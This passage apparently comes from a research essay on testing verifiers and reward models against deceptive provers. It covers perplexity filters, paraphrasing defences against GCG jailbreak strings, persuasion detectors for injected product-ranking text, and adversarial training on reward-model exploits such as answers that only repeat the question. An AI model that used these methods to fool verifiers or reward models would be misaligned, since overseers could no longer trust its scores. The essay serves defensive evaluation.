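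One run per prover is not enough either. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated their experiment in other settings, the flawed verifier did harm in all ten runs, but the size of the harm varied and exceeded two standard errors in only seven.

### What the totals can hide

The researchers should also report false acceptance by perplexity band. Suppose, as an invented example, that the prover trained without a limit wrote 900 of its 1,000 wrong arguments above the threshold T, and that two verifiers each accept 900 in total.

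| Perplexity | Wrong arguments | Accepted by verifier A | Accepted by verifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below T/2 | 50 | 43 | 1 |
| T/2 to T | 50 | 42 | 3 |
| Above T | 900 | 815 | 896 |

Below the threshold, verifier A accepts 85% of wrong arguments and verifier B accepts 4%, which suggests outcomes A and B respectively. These figures can't replace the second training run, because they cover only 100 arguments below the threshold, and a prover trained under the limit may find better ones. The same table for correct arguments would show whether verifier B can distinguish correct from wrong arguments at low perplexity or just rejects most of both.

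A rephrasing control shows whether the verifier responds to an argument's wording. Another model rewrites each accepted wrong argument in plain words, someone confirms that the mistake is still there, and the verifier judges it again. If the verifier now rejects the argument, the original wording helped it pass, and a stricter limit on style might exclude such wording. If the verifier still accepts it, a stricter limit is unlikely to help. When Tiwari and colleagues rephrased solutions scored by a process reward model, more than half of the gain in score remained. Rewriting correct arguments too would show whether rewriting alone changes the verdicts.

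A rewrite can also change the quality of an argument by accident. Li, Xu and colleagues corrected for this when they measured attacks on judges. With s for the judge's mark out of 10 and q for a separate measure of quality from 0 to 1, they calculated

$$0.1\,(s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}}) - (q_{\text{after}} - q_{\text{before}}).$$

If the mark rises from 5 to 8 and quality rises by 0.1, the formula attributes 0.2 to manipulation. That estimate is only as accurate as the measure of quality, which for maths was just whether the final answer was right.

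People also need to rate how natural the arguments look, without knowing where they came from. Morris and colleagues showed people a mix of real and altered film-review sentences and asked which were which. People were right 69.2% of the time with TextFooler's sentences and 58.8% after the team tightened its rules. The tighter rules made the altered sentences harder to spot, but people still did better than the 50% expected from guessing.

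Dyrmishi and colleagues made sure that nobody rating suspicion saw two versions of the same text. They found that non-native readers with professional-level English spotted altered texts most accurately, at 64.6% against 54.8% and 57.0% for the other two groups, so a study should report who its raters were. An automatic check is a poor substitute for raters. A grammar checker found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while people comparing them with the originals reported new errors in 40.6%.

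For arguments, the shuffled mix should include honest solutions with accidental mistakes. Otherwise raters could identify the deceptive arguments just by finding an error. Raters should also judge the style before they check the reasoning, since an argument may look less natural once they know it is wrong.

### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose that the limited prover tries 300 times and the verifier rejects every wrong argument. If the true false acceptance rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the general formula for the highest rate that is still compatible with no failures in n independent trials:

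$$p_{\max} = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}.$$

At 95% confidence (α = 0.05), 300 failed attempts in a row put an upper limit of 0.99% on the prover's success rate. Carter and Woolson, writing about small medical trials, warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because nobody in a small group had a bad reaction. A prover that fools the verifier 0.9% of the time could fail 300 times in a row, yet it would succeed about 90 times in 10,000 attempts.

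The bound applies only to the attacker tested. Kaur points out that a measured failure rate depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule and the threat model as well as the system under test. The 300 arguments are a sample of one trained prover's output, and they do not represent a prover trained differently.

If the question is how often a training method produces a successful deceiver, each training run counts as one trial, so the 300 arguments are not 300 trials. If ten runs all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on that rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, however many arguments each prover wrote.

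### Rewriting text instead of refusing it

If a limit proves too weak, its designers can add other defences. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase every prompt before a chat model read it. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded against three chat models. The attack string came from GCG, the search program that produces gibberish.

| Chat model | Plain request | Request with attack string | Attack string, then paraphrase |
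|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca | 95% | 96% | 88% |

Paraphrasing removed the gibberish attack string from the prompt but kept the harmful request. For Vicuna and Guanaco, this took away nearly all of the attacker's benefit from the string. It hardly protected Alpaca, which complied with most harmful requests even without the string.

The same would happen with arguments. A paraphrase usually drops a garbled string, because the string has no meaning to preserve. But a faithful paraphrase of "Dividing 1,150 by 400 gives 3.25" states the same wrong quotient in other words. If the paraphrasing model corrected the quotient, it would be doing the verifier's job, and nobody could count on it to do so every time.

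Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of the models' answers to ordinary instructions, by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest paraphrasing only prompts that a filter has flagged. Attackers can also adapt to paraphrasing. The team found a prompt that made a Llama 2 model, acting as the paraphraser, reproduce a 10-token attack string exactly, but this required access to the paraphraser's internal parameters, which attackers often lack.

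### Looking for manipulative persuasion

Yu and colleagues combined a perplexity filter with a detector of persuasive writing. In their setting, a language model ranks ten products or web pages, and one seller adds text to push its item up. The filter computes GPT-2 perplexity over 10-token windows. The detector, another language model, scores five persuasive techniques: stacked endorsements, claims of popularity, false urgency, attacks on competitors, and a guided story that ends in a recommendation. A third component checks for text stuffed with search terms and specifications. If any component flags an item, the system moves it to the bottom of the ranking.

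The system detected 89.6% of attacks written as step-by-step reasoning and 96.2% of those written as customer reviews. Almost all of these detections depended on the persuasion detector, since the other two components detected only 1–2% without it. Of 1,776 prompts from StealthRank, an attack that optimises strings, the persuasion detector flagged none and the perplexity filter flagged 22%. The filter would have caught more with a threshold of about 8,800, which suits those product descriptions, than it did with 20,000, so a threshold fixed on one kind of text may not suit another.

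Neither component checks whether a claim is true. Yu and colleagues left this check out on purpose because the detector has no catalogue to compare claims against. The detector flagged 70% of listings with invented expert quotations, but only 2% of those rewritten to sound more authoritative and 3% of those with added statistics, so a false number in a plain sentence would usually pass.

The detector might also work poorly on proofs and worked solutions, because its most useful signal was the guided story, and an honest proof also leads its reader step by step to a conclusion. Without the guided-story signal, detection fell to 59% for the reasoning attacks and 40% for the reviews. A detector for arguments would need new thresholds, and perhaps new techniques to look for. Yu and colleagues did not test an attacker who fully knew the scoring rules and wrote to avoid them.

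Paraphrasing also did well in this setting. On a subset with 105 successful attacks, rewriting every listing in neutral language blocked 98 and the full system blocked 104. Neutral rewriting can therefore remove a persuasive tone as well as gibberish. But it pushed 4.0% of honest items out of the top three, compared with 0.6% for the full system.

### Training the verifier on its own failures

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, improved the verifier itself. They trained a language model to write answers that one reward model, R₁, scored highly and another, R₂, scored low. As long as R₁ scored an answer z to question x above the average ordinary answer, the attacker's reward was

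$$R_1(x,z) - \lambda R_2(x,z),$$

with λ between 8 and 12, so a low score from R₂ mattered a great deal.

The attacker worked on three leading reward models. Human raters, who did not know which attack had produced each answer, confirmed 79% to 100% of the failures it found, depending on the reward model. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the question, and Nvidia's Nemotron 340B gave them to answers without punctuation. Most of the failures described are readable, but the third model rewarded nonsense in the middle of a long text. Zhang and colleagues, whose own attack produced pure gibberish, point out that an attacker confined to a language model's normal writing misses stranger failures.

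Bukharin and colleagues then trained smaller reward models on their usual data plus about 1,000 pairs that ranked an ordinary answer above an attack. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Language models trained with the new reward models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained with conventional ones, although their best quality rose only slightly. The process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding many more examples made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too alike. Li, Wu and Liu's hardened judges also learned mainly to reject the types of text they had seen.

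The method misses flawed arguments that both reward models score highly. For example, if both give a high score to a solution with a wrong quotient, the attacker earns little for writing it, so the solution never enters the training data. On problems with known answers, researchers could avoid this by labelling examples as correct or incorrect, as Kirchner and colleagues did.

A small experiment can show whether any of these additions responds to content. Researchers take correct solutions, change one number in each, carry the error through the later lines, and compare how often the defended verifier accepts the two versions. Perplexity filters, paraphrasing and persuasion detectors should make almost no difference, because they act on style, which is the same in both versions. A program that redoes the arithmetic should reject only the altered version. The retrained reward models' behavior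 is harder to predict, because the attacks they learned from were usually poor answers that were also badly written.
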